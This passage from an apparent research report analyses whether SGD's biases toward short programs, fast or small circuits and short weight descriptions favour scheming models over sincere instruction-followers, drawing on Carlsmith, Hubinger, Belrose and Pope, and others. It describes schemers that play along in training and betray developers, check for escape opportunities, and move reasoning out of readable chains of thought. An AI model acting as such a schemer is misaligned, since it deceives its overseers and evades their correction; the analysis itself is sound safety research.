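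Whether a saving of 7 or 50 bits is small depends on how SGD selects for simplicity. Carlsmith compares the saving with the model's total capacity. This fits the explanation he finds most compelling, that SGD favors simpler algorithms because they free up parameters that can increase reward elsewhere. Fifty spare parameters out of a trillion would add almost no reward. Under the halving rule, however, 50 bits give odds of about 10^15 to 1, and even 7 bits give 128 to 1. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to be assuming something like that rule and declines to assume it himself. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how strongly SGD favors each bit saved, and counting the bits needed for different goals can't settle that.

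Very strong selection for simplicity would also have strange consequences. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal that a detailed world model could express, SGD should produce hydrogen maximizers even if training was only about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, and the CoinRun agents give some reason to doubt it too, since the "go right" behavior they learned had led to reward in every training level. Goals that matter during training may take fewer bits to point to, but that would also apply to the intended goal and the reward, which both matter a great deal during training.

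Hubinger's decomposition may also leave out some of the bits a schemer needs. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop complying. Hubinger holds that this reasoning takes time but no extra weights, because a general planner will do it unprompted. Carlsmith thinks the reasoning might need extra weights too.

Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* describes a rival to the schemer, one that pursues reward, or being deployed, for its own sake. Like a schemer, a fitness-seeker has a single goal that applies everywhere, but it doesn't need machinery for checking whether playing along still serves some further end. If training never exercises that machinery in a schemer, the machinery might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. In the database example, 7 bits of such machinery would be enough to cancel the schemer's minimum lead, and reasoning about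 when to betray its developers would probably take more.

### Counting goals

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals rather than a comparison of individual ones. In Carlsmith's version, a model that gets high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. More of the models that get high reward are therefore schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a hazier version, which is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer and that the possibility deserves substantial weight.

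Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both forms in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They parody the reasoning with a network trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. After training on 992 pairs, 19,999^99,999,008 functions still fit the data, and practically all of them get most other sums wrong. Real networks learn to add, even though counting functions would predict that they memorize the 992 answers and fail on everything else.

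This is true even though networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that trained image classifiers to fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. These classifiers were often close, in the space of weights, to the ones that ordinary SGD found, one of which got 98.5% of new cases right.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of goals in a class doesn't measure how likely training is to produce a member of it. Inferring likelihood from that number requires a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility, so the result depends on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide them into "schemer" and "not a schemer", each gets 50%. They also doubt that networks will have a separate slot for a goal. A planner that can serve any goal has to store a lot of information it doesn't need for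 its current goal, so they expect heuristics specialised for the task instead. That would make Hubinger's three classes the wrong candidates, since none of them is a heuristic bundle like D.

Carlsmith replied in the comments with an analogy. Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that's all we know, a Chinese restaurant is a good guess. Then we learn that Bob recently went golfing, even though the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Guessing the most common option would have been wrong about his leisure, but that hardly changes what we should think about his dinner. Similarly, the fact that SGD doesn't overfit is evidence against schemers only if it reveals a bias in SGD that disfavors schemers. An obvious candidate is a bias toward simplicity, but then we still have to ask whether schemers are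 simple.

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of functions. Under the Solomonoff prior, a program whose behavior is fully determined by its first n bits has probability 2^(−n), whatever bits follow. Suppose a simple rule that fits the data takes n bits, while a memorizing program takes 2n bits plus m bits to specify its answers on unseen inputs. The 2^m possible memorizing programs each have probability 2^(−2n−m), so their combined probability is 2^(−2n). The simple rule is therefore 2^n times as likely as all of them together. With programs counted instead of functions, the argument correctly predicts that networks won't just memorize.

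Hubinger then applies the same method to goals. Let a be the length in bits of the simplest aligned goal, l the number of bits it takes to have some long-term goal, and b the number of further bits that specify which one. With a = 30, l = 20 and b = 40, each particular long-term goal takes 60 bits, twice as many as the aligned goal. But there are 2^40 of them, each with probability 2^(−60), so their total probability is 2^(−20), compared with 2^(−30) for the aligned goal. Schemers as a class are therefore 1,024 times as likely as the aligned model.

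So the number of goals does matter if we weight each goal by its length. The conclusion then depends on the assumption that l is smaller than a. Another commenter pointed out that Hubinger's model also allows only one goal that earns full reward without scheming, and Hubinger agreed. If 1,024 different stand-ins for the reward, at 30 bits each, could earn full reward without scheming, the example would be a tie.

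A co-author of the essay replied that weighting programs by length is a substantive assumption rather than indifference, and saw no reason why conclusions about Turing machines should carry over to neural networks. Hubinger would be happy to count over a network's actual parameters, but doesn't think we understand that space well enough. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly argues that counting arguments are invalid unless they are grounded in the prior of real neural networks. This seems right, and in practice it means measuring parameter-space volume.

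### What pretraining changes

The comparison so far treats a model as if a single round of training built it from scratch. Developers of language models first pretrain a model to predict a vast amount of mostly human text, and only later train it to follow instructions, as part of post-training. The relevant quantity for post-training is therefore the number of extra bits needed to follow instructions given the pretrained weights. Human text is full of people doing what others ask, so this number could be small.

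*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives a reason why a trained instruction-follower might not be simple. If a prompt describes a helpful assistant, the pretrained model gets the description as input and doesn't have to store it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly, has to put the description into the weights. The full description could be long, possibly longer than the description of a schemer that has a simple goal and works out for itself what earns reward.

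The same report also discusses a theoretical result that points the other way. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model's predictions. If training with this penalty converges, the probability of a text x becomes proportional to

p0(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where p0 is the pretrained model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If two texts earn the same reward, the odds between them stay exactly as they were after pretraining. On this account the pretrained model is the inductive bias. Suppose it produces a sincere helper a thousand times as often as someone pretending to be one. If their texts earn equal reward, sincere help remains a thousand times as likely. The report warns that "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" can both fit the reward, and the formula doesn't say which of them pretraining made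 more probable. It's also a result about outputs at convergence, whereas real training runs often stop early.

Hubinger is less worried about pretraining itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats predicting text as about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which would leave schemers little or no advantage in simplicity. Carlsmith is puzzled about why prediction error should be simpler than reward. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay objected to what does seem an implausible implication of the argument, that a model would be much safer if its training data came from a simple rule, such as every page linked from Reddit with more than three upvotes.

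Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured something close to the number of extra bits a pretrained model needs to follow instructions. They define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. The program can use the model's weights, which don't count towards its length. They searched for short programs of several kinds, including compressed prompts, compressed training examples and small sets of additional weights. They tested instruction-following on IFEval, a benchmark where software can check whether each instruction was followed.

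For Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the results were as follows.

| Starting weights | Best IFEval score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.6% | not stated |
| Pretrained | 68.5% | about 25 million bits for the best score |
| Post-trained | at least as good | little gain beyond 10,000 bits |

Twenty-five million bits is about 3 megabytes, or roughly 0.02% of the model's size at 16 bits per weight. These lengths are upper bounds, and they leave out the standard Python libraries the programs use. The post-training data included training data for IFEval, which may explain part of the final drop.

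The 25 million bits are half a million times Carlsmith's 50, but the programs have to supply whatever skills and formats the pretrained model doesn't readily use, while Carlsmith's estimate covers only the choice of what to aim for. A schemer that follows instructions during training needs those skills too, so the bits needed for them don't affect the comparison. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't measure how many bits a fixed goal would take.

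Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that pretraining makes the intended behaviour the simplest fit to the feedback, so models will correct some of their trainers' mistakes. In support, they cite earlier experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of its errors. They expect the correction to fail when errors are systematic, as when human raters consistently favour flattery. To address this, they propose attaching a description of the evaluator to each training example, then in deployment describing a better evaluator than any described in training.

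Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles. When asked for unbiased answers, the model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases if the articles had accurate labels for their slant, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. It had scored 82.0% before this training. Without labels, the model's earlier ability to be even-handed didn't correct the slant, and accurate labels restored only part of what it had lost. Harris and colleagues treat the result as directional because the grader was an AI model closely related to the one that wrote the training articles.

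The other experiment is more informative about ties. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1, and wrongly accepting it earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how much the evaluator liked agreement. If s was spread evenly over that range, accepting and rejecting wrong answers earned the same on average. Training without labels barely changed the false-positive rate, which went from 47.4% to 47.9%, so the model's existing habit determined how often it accepted wrong answers. When the model was trained with labels that revealed s and given a label of zero at test time, the rate fell to 21.6%. That is an average over nine runs, of which six learned to respond strongly to the labels and three stayed sycophantic.

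Harris and colleagues did not measure complexity, so their explanation in terms of simplicity remains a conjecture. They did show that a model can take its standard from a description in the input, even when that description did not appear in training, which is the kind of generalization an instruction-follower needs. But both models had already had post-training, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of this ability comes from pretraining alone.

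Pretraining also matters because reinforcement learning rarely pushes a model to the highest possible reward. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many current models probably finish training without trying certain cheats that would have earned more reward, so they stay closer to their pretrained behaviour. This helps instruction-followers when the reward is flawed. If disobeying an instruction sometimes earns more reward, an instruction-follower scores lower than policies that disobey, and simplicity alone won't preserve it under strong enough optimization. Developers can try to remove this disadvantage by changing the training instructions to request the behaviour that is actually rewarded.

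### If we measure something else

If the world model already contains a complex goal, pointing to it could take thousands fewer bits than writing it out in full, so the pointer should be shorter in any reasonable language. It probably takes fewer parameters too. But on Carlsmith's figures, a pointer to the developers' wishes and a pointer to some simpler long-term goal differ by at most about 50 bits. The choice of language could reverse a difference that small, so we can't use program length to determine whether schemers are simpler than instruction-followers. It could also reverse the 10-bit difference on the grid, where E is longer than a fixed-target policy.

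Hubinger's three classes tie if we score only behaviour on the training inputs, because they behave identically there. Their functions differ only on inputs where a schemer would stop pretending to cooperate. A count of weights could favour schemers or the other two classes, depending on whether a schemer's extra reasoning needs its own weights.

The drop from 25 million bits to about 10,000 after post-training is far too large for a change of description language to undo. But it measures how well a model follows instructions, and a schemer would follow them just as well during training.

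## Does the ranking reverse when computation is counted?

Program length doesn't measure how long a program runs. C takes about 300 bits to write down, but it tries every sequence of moves in order of length. If the agent and target are in opposite corners of the open grid, the shortest route has 20 moves, and C simulates all 366 billion shorter sequences before it finds one that works. B only compares coordinates and then takes a step. Counting computation should therefore help B, and it might help D too, because looking up a move in a table is quick.

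### Gates, depth and running time

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* sorts several measures of computation by type of machine. For a program that runs step by step, we can count the steps on the slowest input or the average over inputs. For a circuit, we can count all the gates (its size) or only those on the longest path from an input to an output (its depth). Depth determines how long the answer takes if all the gates can work in parallel.

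A program can stop searching early when the target is close, but a loop-free circuit can't repeat a step, so it needs separate gates for every round of search that any input might require. Those gates count towards the circuit's size even if most inputs don't need them.

Levin's Kt, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, combines program length and running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of length(p) + log2(running time of p), over all programs p that output x

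Each doubling of the running time therefore adds one bit of complexity. Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002) bases a prior on a similar tradeoff between program length and running time. Alignment researchers now use the term "speed prior" more loosely. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) applies it to various preferences for less computation, including those for small or shallow circuits.

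Kt penalizes search only lightly because it takes the logarithm of time. On the slowest input of the open grid, C tries 366 billion sequences per move, which adds only about 38 bits to its 300, for a total of about 338. Breadth-first search finds equally short routes with far less work. It marks the target's cell, then in each round marks every free cell next to a marked one, until the marks reach the agent. Suppose a program for this takes 350 bits. Its 12,000 or so steps add about 14 bits, for a total of 364, so C's score is still lower. But if walls turn the grid into a single winding corridor with a 70-move route, C has to try about 2^138 sequences and its score rises to about 438, while breadth-first search stays at about 365.

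Both versions of search are still simpler than D's table, which takes at least 12,000 bits, and B is still simpler than both on the open grid. Kt changes which search algorithm is simpler, but it doesn't reverse the ranking.

### Building the search out of gates

In each round of breadth-first search, a cell becomes marked if it is free and either it or one of its neighbours was already marked. That takes four OR gates and one AND gate. No route needs more than 120 moves, so the marking takes at most

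120 rounds × 121 cells × 5 gates = 72,600 gates

The circuit also has to record the order in which it marked the cells, so that it can determine the agent's first move. That brings the total to roughly 100,000.

B needs about 40 gates to compare two pairs of four-bit coordinates, while A needs three to check whether the agent is in the top row.

D's table for the open grid fits into about 7,000 gates if its rows share gates, and it probably needs more than 500. Specifying a gate's type and two inputs takes about 22 bits in a circuit of 500 gates, so there are only about 2^11,000 circuits that small, far too few to compute most of the 2^12,100 flawless tables.

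| Policy | Program length | Gates, open grid | Gates, random walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, go to the corner | about 50 bits | 3 | 3, but walls can stop it |
| B, compare coordinates | about 100 bits | about 40 | about 40, but walls can stop it |
| C, as breadth-first search | about 350 bits | over 12,000 | about 100,000 |
| D, table | 12,000 to 29,040 bits on the open grid | 500 to 7,000 | about 10^38 |

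On the open grid, 20 rounds of search are enough, but they take 12,100 gates before the circuit chooses a move. C's circuit is therefore larger than D's, even though C's program is far shorter than D's table. The table has an even greater advantage in circuit depth, since a lookup needs about 20 gates in sequence and 20 rounds of search need about 80.

(The figure for C is the size of one particular circuit. The smallest circuit for the same function on the open grid is no larger than B's, which contains no search at all.)

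Random walls reverse the result again. The best move can depend on any of the wall cells, so a policy that always makes the best move needs at least 136 gates just to read all its input bits. B has fewer gates than that, so it can't always make the best move. The table grows to about 10^38 gates, which makes search clearly a better choice than the table.

Ten patches of 20 bits were enough to make B as long as C, but it would take about 400 patches to make B's circuit as large as the search circuit. This assumes that each patch checks a cell next to the agent, which takes about 250 gates, most of them to select the right cell from the 121. Measured by circuit size, heuristics therefore stay smaller than search for much longer as the task gets harder. Search is the smaller option only if the agent still gets stuck too often after a few hundred patches.

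Following instructions also adds more complexity when measured by circuit size than by program length. The programs for E and for a policy that always goes to object 7 differed by only a few bits. With 1,024 objects, E's circuit needs about 17,500 extra gates to select the right object's coordinates, while the fixed policy's circuit can be wired directly to object 7. But a schemer that follows instructions during training needs the same selector, so the extra gates don't make schemers any more likely than sincere instruction-followers.

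### Search on a fixed budget

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov argues that counting computation weakens the case for learned optimizers. A human programmer usually looks for a short program that solves a problem exactly, whereas deep learning fixes the amount of computation and looks for the weights that make the best use of it. In Vendrov's example, a network has 100 kilobytes of working memory and can take at most 50 sequential steps of 100 million simple arithmetic operations each. Any memory or computation used to evaluate candidate plans is unavailable for running a better policy directly, which the compression argument for search does not take into account.

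Each layer of a network can carry out one round of breadth-first search, so 50 layers can find any route of up to 50 moves. That is more than enough for the open grid, but this search would miss a 70-move route through the snaking corridor. The network could do better by learning to recognise common wall patterns, especially if long corridors are rare in training.

The argument applies only to search that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. Vendrov explicitly allows for other kinds of optimization, such as a thermostat that compares the current temperature with a desired one. B does much the same with coordinates. So even if Vendrov is right, SGD might still produce policies that represent a goal and steer towards it, though they wouldn't be maximizers in this report's sense.

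Vendrov also allows that search may win in domains with few regularities, such as randomized mazes. It may also win when training has to pass the policy through a channel with limited capacity. Evolution had to fit the instructions for building a brain into a genome, which favours short descriptions. Current networks have no such bottleneck, but Vendrov suggests that limited bandwidth between training sites could create one.

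The main reply is Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), which argues that efficient search usually breaks a problem into subproblems and uses heuristics to decide which to look at, rather than going through whole plans one at a time. A general way to get heuristics is to drop some constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, and the search can then start with the directions that reduce this distance.

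On our grid, B solves the problem as if there were no walls. A search could use B's comparison to decide which cells to explore first, so the two policies can be combined. Vendrov called general heuristic generators a strong argument for expecting this sort of search and updated "substantially" towards it, while still rejecting the compression argument. Heuristics let a program stop sooner on most inputs, but they reduce circuit size less, because a fixed circuit still needs enough gates for the mazes where the heuristic is misleading.

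### Can the smallest circuit have its own aims?

If counting computation removes unnecessary search, it may also remove unnecessary scheming. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an agent with its own aims that solves the problem only because doing so serves those aims.

Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit that performs a task well couldn't implement an agent that first works out whether to perform well. A circuit with fewer gates could skip that reasoning by fixing the answer as "yes", and it would then have no way of deciding otherwise later.

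Turning this into a proof is hard, partly because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon. The obvious proof would also need an efficient procedure that takes any circuit containing a daemon and returns a smaller one without it. But a daemon's reasoning could be scrambled cryptographically, so that no efficient procedure can find the part to remove. The smaller circuit might still exist, but we couldn't prove it this way.

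Hubinger argued in 2019 that the smallest circuit that performs well enough on a task can be deceptive. He starts with a collection of tasks, such as classifying an image given a set of labelled examples. The tasks are so varied that the smallest circuit that does well on them on average searches for a model that suits the task at hand and then runs it, instead of storing a solution to each task. Hubinger then merges the collection into one large task that begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random. Expected performance on the merged task equals average performance on the collection, so the same circuit is still the smallest that performs well enough. If its search finds a deceptive model for at least one of the original tasks, the circuit behaves deceptively on some inputs to the merged task.

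A fast search finds programs that are easy to find, which aren't necessarily fast. *Musings on the Speed Prior* expects them to be the simple ones. If simple programs tend to be schemers, selecting for small circuits can produce a circuit whose internal search favors schemers.

The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that the smallest circuit searches. Hubinger argues that it would search rather than store good policies directly, because a table grows with the number of problems while a learning algorithm doesn't. The grid partly supports this, since the table needs vastly more gates than breadth-first search when there are walls, though fewer when there are none. But a circuit full of good heuristics might be smaller than both. Vendrov rejects the premise for modern tasks and architectures, partly because Vendrov uses "search" more narrowly than Hubinger does.

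The merging step isn't specific to deception, which enters the proof only through the other premise, that the search finds a deceptive model for some task. If we replaced "deceptive" with "plays chess badly", the same proof would show that some minimal circuit plays chess badly on some input. So the construction shows that a small circuit isn't guaranteed to be safe, but it gives no reason to think that deception is common among small circuits. The problem also isn't specific to speed priors. As Hubinger notes, the simplest search algorithm needn't use the same standard of simplicity as the process that selected it.

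### Trading bits for steps

Real training presumably favours some mixture of short and fast programs, if it favours either. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous 2022 essay, compares three optimizers to work out what such a mixture would mean for schemers.

- The honest optimizer stores a way to identify the objective that training rewards, then pursues it.
- The simple deceiver is the schemer from Hubinger's comparison, which stores only a very simple goal and has to work out on every task how to play along.
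- The fast deceiver stores both objectives, plus a test for whether training is over. It pursues the rewarded objective until the test comes out positive.

The fast deceiver is longer than the honest optimizer, because it stores an additional goal and a test, and slower, because it has to run the test. No mixture of length and speed favours it. The simple deceiver is slower too, but it may be shorter. If g is the number of steps that training treats as equivalent to one bit, the simple deceiver beats the honest optimizer when

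g × (bits saved) > extra steps

(The essay prints the inequality the other way round, but its argument requires this direction.)

Suppose the simple deceiver needs 1,000 extra steps. If it saves 50 bits, Carlsmith's upper estimate in an earlier comparison, it wins when a bit is worth more than 20 steps. If it saves only 7 bits, a bit must be worth at least 143 steps.

According to the essay, storing a fact should take less computation than working it out again, because a search also has to consider several wrong answers. It cites chess software, where an older program needs exponentially more computing power to match one written a few years later. This suggests that good heuristics can replace a lot of search. But human programmers wrote those heuristics, so the example doesn't show at what rate SGD trades search for heuristics.

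Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion using different units. In a network that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, ten steps of reasoning about whether to play along would use about 0.1% of the computation. A simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith guesses that schemers lose more on speed than they gain on simplicity, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and thinks both effects could be too small to distinguish from noise.

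The comparison of percentages assumes that a percent of the computation matters about as much as a percent of the parameters. Kt weighs them very differently. Under Kt, increasing the running time from 10,000 steps to 10,010 adds about 0.0014 bits, so a 7-bit saving would far outweigh it. If each step added a full bit instead, the same reasoning would add 10 bits, which would outweigh a 7-bit saving but not a 50-bit one. To predict the ranking, we therefore need to know how many bits to add for running time, and whether to base them on the number of steps or its logarithm, as well as that speed counts against schemers.

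Memory could reduce the computation that scheming requires. A schemer might work out once that it should do well in training and store the conclusion. Carlsmith points out that the stored conclusion would take up parameters, just as a goal does, and that SGD might then keep the conclusion and discard the reasoning and goals that led to it. Whether there is a chance to escape is harder to store, because the answer can change. A cautious schemer might have to keep checking, especially if its developers set traps.

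The comparison also assumes that an optimizer has a general planning routine into which training can insert different goals. A commenter objected that this routine is itself an optimizer that training has to find, and doubted that SGD would produce one whose goals were neatly separate from its planning. The essay's author replied that heuristics tied to a particular goal would only make deception require more computation, since a model that had learned to pursue one objective would lack the heuristics for another. That seems right for a model that switches goals partway through training, but it bears less on whether SGD would produce an optimizer in the first place.

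### Does double descent count against speed?

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger also gives an empirical argument that selecting for speed would work badly. It relies on double descent, which Hubinger's *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019) credits Mikhail Belkin and colleagues with discovering. As a network gets larger, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak at around the size where the network can only just fit all its training data, then falls again. If we treat smaller networks as faster, the fastest network that fits the data is at the peak, where generalization is worst.

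Hubinger replies that we could penalize depth instead of size. Networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform about equally well, so making them shallower needn't hurt performance much. A commenter objected that double descent experiments vary a network's width, which barely affects speed if the units in a layer work in parallel. On that view, the experiments are evidence only about circuit size, not depth.

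Double descent now looks like weaker evidence than it did in that debate, even about size. The peak in test error is most pronounced when some training labels are wrong, because a network with barely enough capacity has to distort its whole function to fit them. Stopping training early or penalizing large weights can shrink or remove the peak. Large language models mostly aren't in this situation, because they are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times and never fit all of it. Developers also often get better results from the same training compute by training a smaller model on more text.

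The smallest network that SGD can fit to the data also differs from the smallest circuit that fits it. On the open grid, where the rewards contain no errors, a 40-gate circuit earns full reward and generalizes to every placement. Double descent is a good reason to avoid a network just large enough to memorize noisy data, but it is weak evidence against penalizing computation in general.

Hubinger's other example of poor generalization is harder to dismiss. In it, a model learns to predict spheres bouncing around in a box, and in the training data each sphere collides only with its near neighbours. A short program would apply one rule to every pair of spheres. A fast program would check only the nearby pairs, which saves time during training but fails once the spheres mix. Hubinger notes that more varied training data would fix this. The grid has the same problem. If the target is always in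 the corner, A is enough, and it takes 3 gates instead of B's 40.

### Easy inputs and longer reasoning

The effect of a speed penalty also depends on whether it applies to the slowest input or to the average across inputs. Paul Colognese, in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), argues that a limit on the maximum does little to prevent scheming, because a model can scheme on easy inputs, where it has computation left over. A penalty on the average discourages this because it counts the computation used on every input.

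Breadth-first search on the open grid needs up to 20 rounds, but the average distance to the target is only 7.3 moves, so a limit of 20 rounds would leave nearly 13 unused on average. A standard network has a similar limit because it runs all its layers on every input, and leaving some of them idle doesn't reduce computation. Colognese considers designs that would penalize average computation instead, such as networks that can answer from an early layer or run repeatedly until they are ready to answer. However, a model that was already deceptive could deliberately do badly in the early stages to get more time.

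Many current language models already vary how much they compute by writing out a chain of thought before answering, since each token (a word or part of one) takes another pass through the network. A 2024 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare lists chain of thought as a search method, alongside generating several answers and keeping the best. Having only fifty layers no longer rules out solving the 70-move corridor, because the model can write down how far it has got and continue. Vendrov had thought that the recursive structure of search would favour it only in recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, and not in transformers, the usual design for language models. But a transformer that reads its own reasoning arguably feeds its results back into itself too.

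How much training penalises this extra computation now depends on how developers set up the reward. If they deduct some reward for each token, they create an average-case speed penalty. If they only set a maximum length, search carries no penalty up to that limit. If they reward correct answers and don't penalise length, training can favour longer reasoning wherever it helps. The ranking then moves back towards the one by program length, in which a short search routine is simpler than a large collection of heuristics.

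The amount of computation needed for scheming changes too. Carlsmith assumed in his estimate that the model has to decide to play along on every pass. If it can write that decision down once and refer back to it, the extra computation is spread over the whole answer. Carlsmith suggests making models plan in scratchpads that humans can read, which would at least expose this reasoning. But a penalty per token doesn't apply to reasoning that fits inside a single pass, and ten serial steps would fit easily. Penalizing long chains of thought could therefore move some reasoning out of the text and into the network's layers, where it avoids the penalty and is harder to see.

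## Which policies need the fewest bits of weights?

SGD adjusts the weights of one fixed architecture, not programs or gates, so we could measure a policy's simplicity by the number of bits needed to write down its weights. Depending on the architecture, this measure can behave like program length or like circuit size.

### Sending a network in bits

The minimum description length (MDL) principle treats learning as compression. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the right answers for a set of inputs that both of them already have. In a two-part code, she first sends a model and then sends the answers, using the model's predictions to shorten them. The total length is

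|H| + |D : H|

where |H| is the number of bits for the model and |D : H| is the number of bits for the data given the model. An answer to which the model gave probability p takes log2(1/p) bits. MDL chooses the model with the smallest total.

Suppose the data are B's moves in N random placements on the open grid, which take 2N bits to send without a model. B fits into a tiny network whose inputs are the agent's and target's coordinates. The network has one hidden unit per direction, which computes how far the target lies in that direction, or zero if it doesn't. Multiplying the two vertical distances by 11 makes any vertical difference outrank the largest horizontal one, which is 10. This network has 12 non-zero weights. If the architecture has room for 64 hidden units, each non-zero weight takes about 10 bits to locate and 5 bits for its value. B therefore takes about 180 bits, and sending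 it first shortens the total message once N exceeds 90. A needs three non-zero weights, or 45 bits.

For large networks, researchers use proxies for the number of bits. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. Pruning sets as many weights as possible to zero and counts the rest. The weight norm adds up the sizes of the weights (L1) or their squares (L2). It is the easiest proxy to use in training because SGD can minimise it directly. Developers routinely do this through weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

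A small weight can still take many bits, though. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.02234, which is smaller than 0.1 but needs a longer fraction, 1117/50,000 instead of 1/10. In principle, a single weight with enough digits could hold an entire text. The norm also depends on scale. Halving all the output weights in B's network halves its four scores but doesn't change which is highest, so we can make those weights as small as we like without changing B's choices.

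Alice can send a weight less precisely if small errors in it barely change the output. Solutions that tolerate such errors therefore take fewer bits, which is also the idea behind the local learning coefficient.

All of this assumes a list of right answers, which reinforcement learning doesn't supply. The nearest equivalent is to trade bits of policy against lost reward, at an exchange rate that somebody has to choose. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, trained reinforcement-learning algorithms to give up some performance for a shorter description. The resulting algorithms matched human exploration better than several standard methods did. But the study was about people, and it imposed the pressure toward short descriptions, so it didn't test whether SGD favours them without that pressure. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues,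 in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, rewarded agents for compressible sequences of actions. This often improved learning in tasks such as walking and running, but a very large network can still produce compressible actions, so the method doesn't measure how many bits the weights need.

### Using the learner as the code

Another kind of code sends no weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes a version in which Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure. Alice encodes the first batch of answers using the untrained network's predictions. Both then train their copies on that batch, and Alice encodes the next batch using the improved predictions. At the end, Bob has all the answers and can train the same final network as Alice.

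This is called prequential ("predictive sequential") coding. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) used it to compress the labels of MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed length.

That figure covers the answers and the network together. To estimate the network's share, we subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same answers using the final network's predictions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the remainder as the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If a network learning B's moves needs an average of 1 bit more than the final network for each of the first 500 placements, and no extra bits after that, its description length is 500 bits, however many weights it has.

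By this measure, a network is simple if the learner picks it up from few examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats the code length as information relative to a learning algorithm. This makes the measure practical, but it can also make our argument circular. If SGD is the learner, "SGD favours simple policies" comes close to meaning "SGD favours policies that SGD learns easily", which is Carlsmith's trivial simplicity again. A prequential score is useful evidence only if we measure it in one setting and use it to predict what happens in another.

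### Loops that the network has to copy

A plain network has the same problem as a loop-free circuit. Each layer runs once and has its own weights, so every round of C's search needs a new copy of the same weights.

We can count the copies for breadth-first search. One threshold unit can decide whether to mark a cell, using a weight for the cell itself, one for each of its four neighbours, one for whether the cell is free, and a threshold. That makes 7 numbers. With 121 cells and 120 rounds, a plain network needs up to

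7 × 121 × 120 = 101,640 weights

before it picks a move. A standard transformer uses the same weights at every position but different ones in each layer. With one position per cell, it needs 7 × 120 = 840. If the layers share weights as well, 7 are enough for the whole search, plus perhaps a few dozen to read off the first move.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, worked out when a code for transformer weights can match program length. They built a transformer that acts as an interpreter, with layers that run a program stored in learned tokens before the input. If the layers share weights, which are suitably quantised, and the developer adjusts the number of program tokens, the weights can be encoded in about as many bits as the program plus the logarithm of the available memory. Without any of these measures, the bound on the number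 of bits grows in proportion to the memory and the number of steps, however short the program is.

They call a code asymptotically optimal if, as the network gets more memory and time, its best total length comes within a fixed constant of that of the best program-based code. They proved that such codes exist for transformers, including one that SGD can optimize because it changes smoothly with the weights. As with K, the constant doesn't matter in the limit, but it could easily be larger than the 200-bit difference between B and C.

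Weight norm can approach program length too. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers whose weights are all multiples of some fixed δ. This rules out shrinking the weights for free. For a function f with a large K, the smallest possible norm (measured in units of δ) approaches

K(f) / log2 K(f)

The formula has a logarithm because most of the information is in which weights are non-zero, and each location in a large network takes many bits to specify. For K values of 100 and 300 bits, the formula gives about 15 and 36 weights, but it isn't reliable for policies this short because the weights needed to interpret the program would outnumber these. Musat's result also covers only the best possible weights, not the ones training finds, and Musat's preliminary results suggest that drawing weights at random doesn't reproduce a preference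 for short programs.

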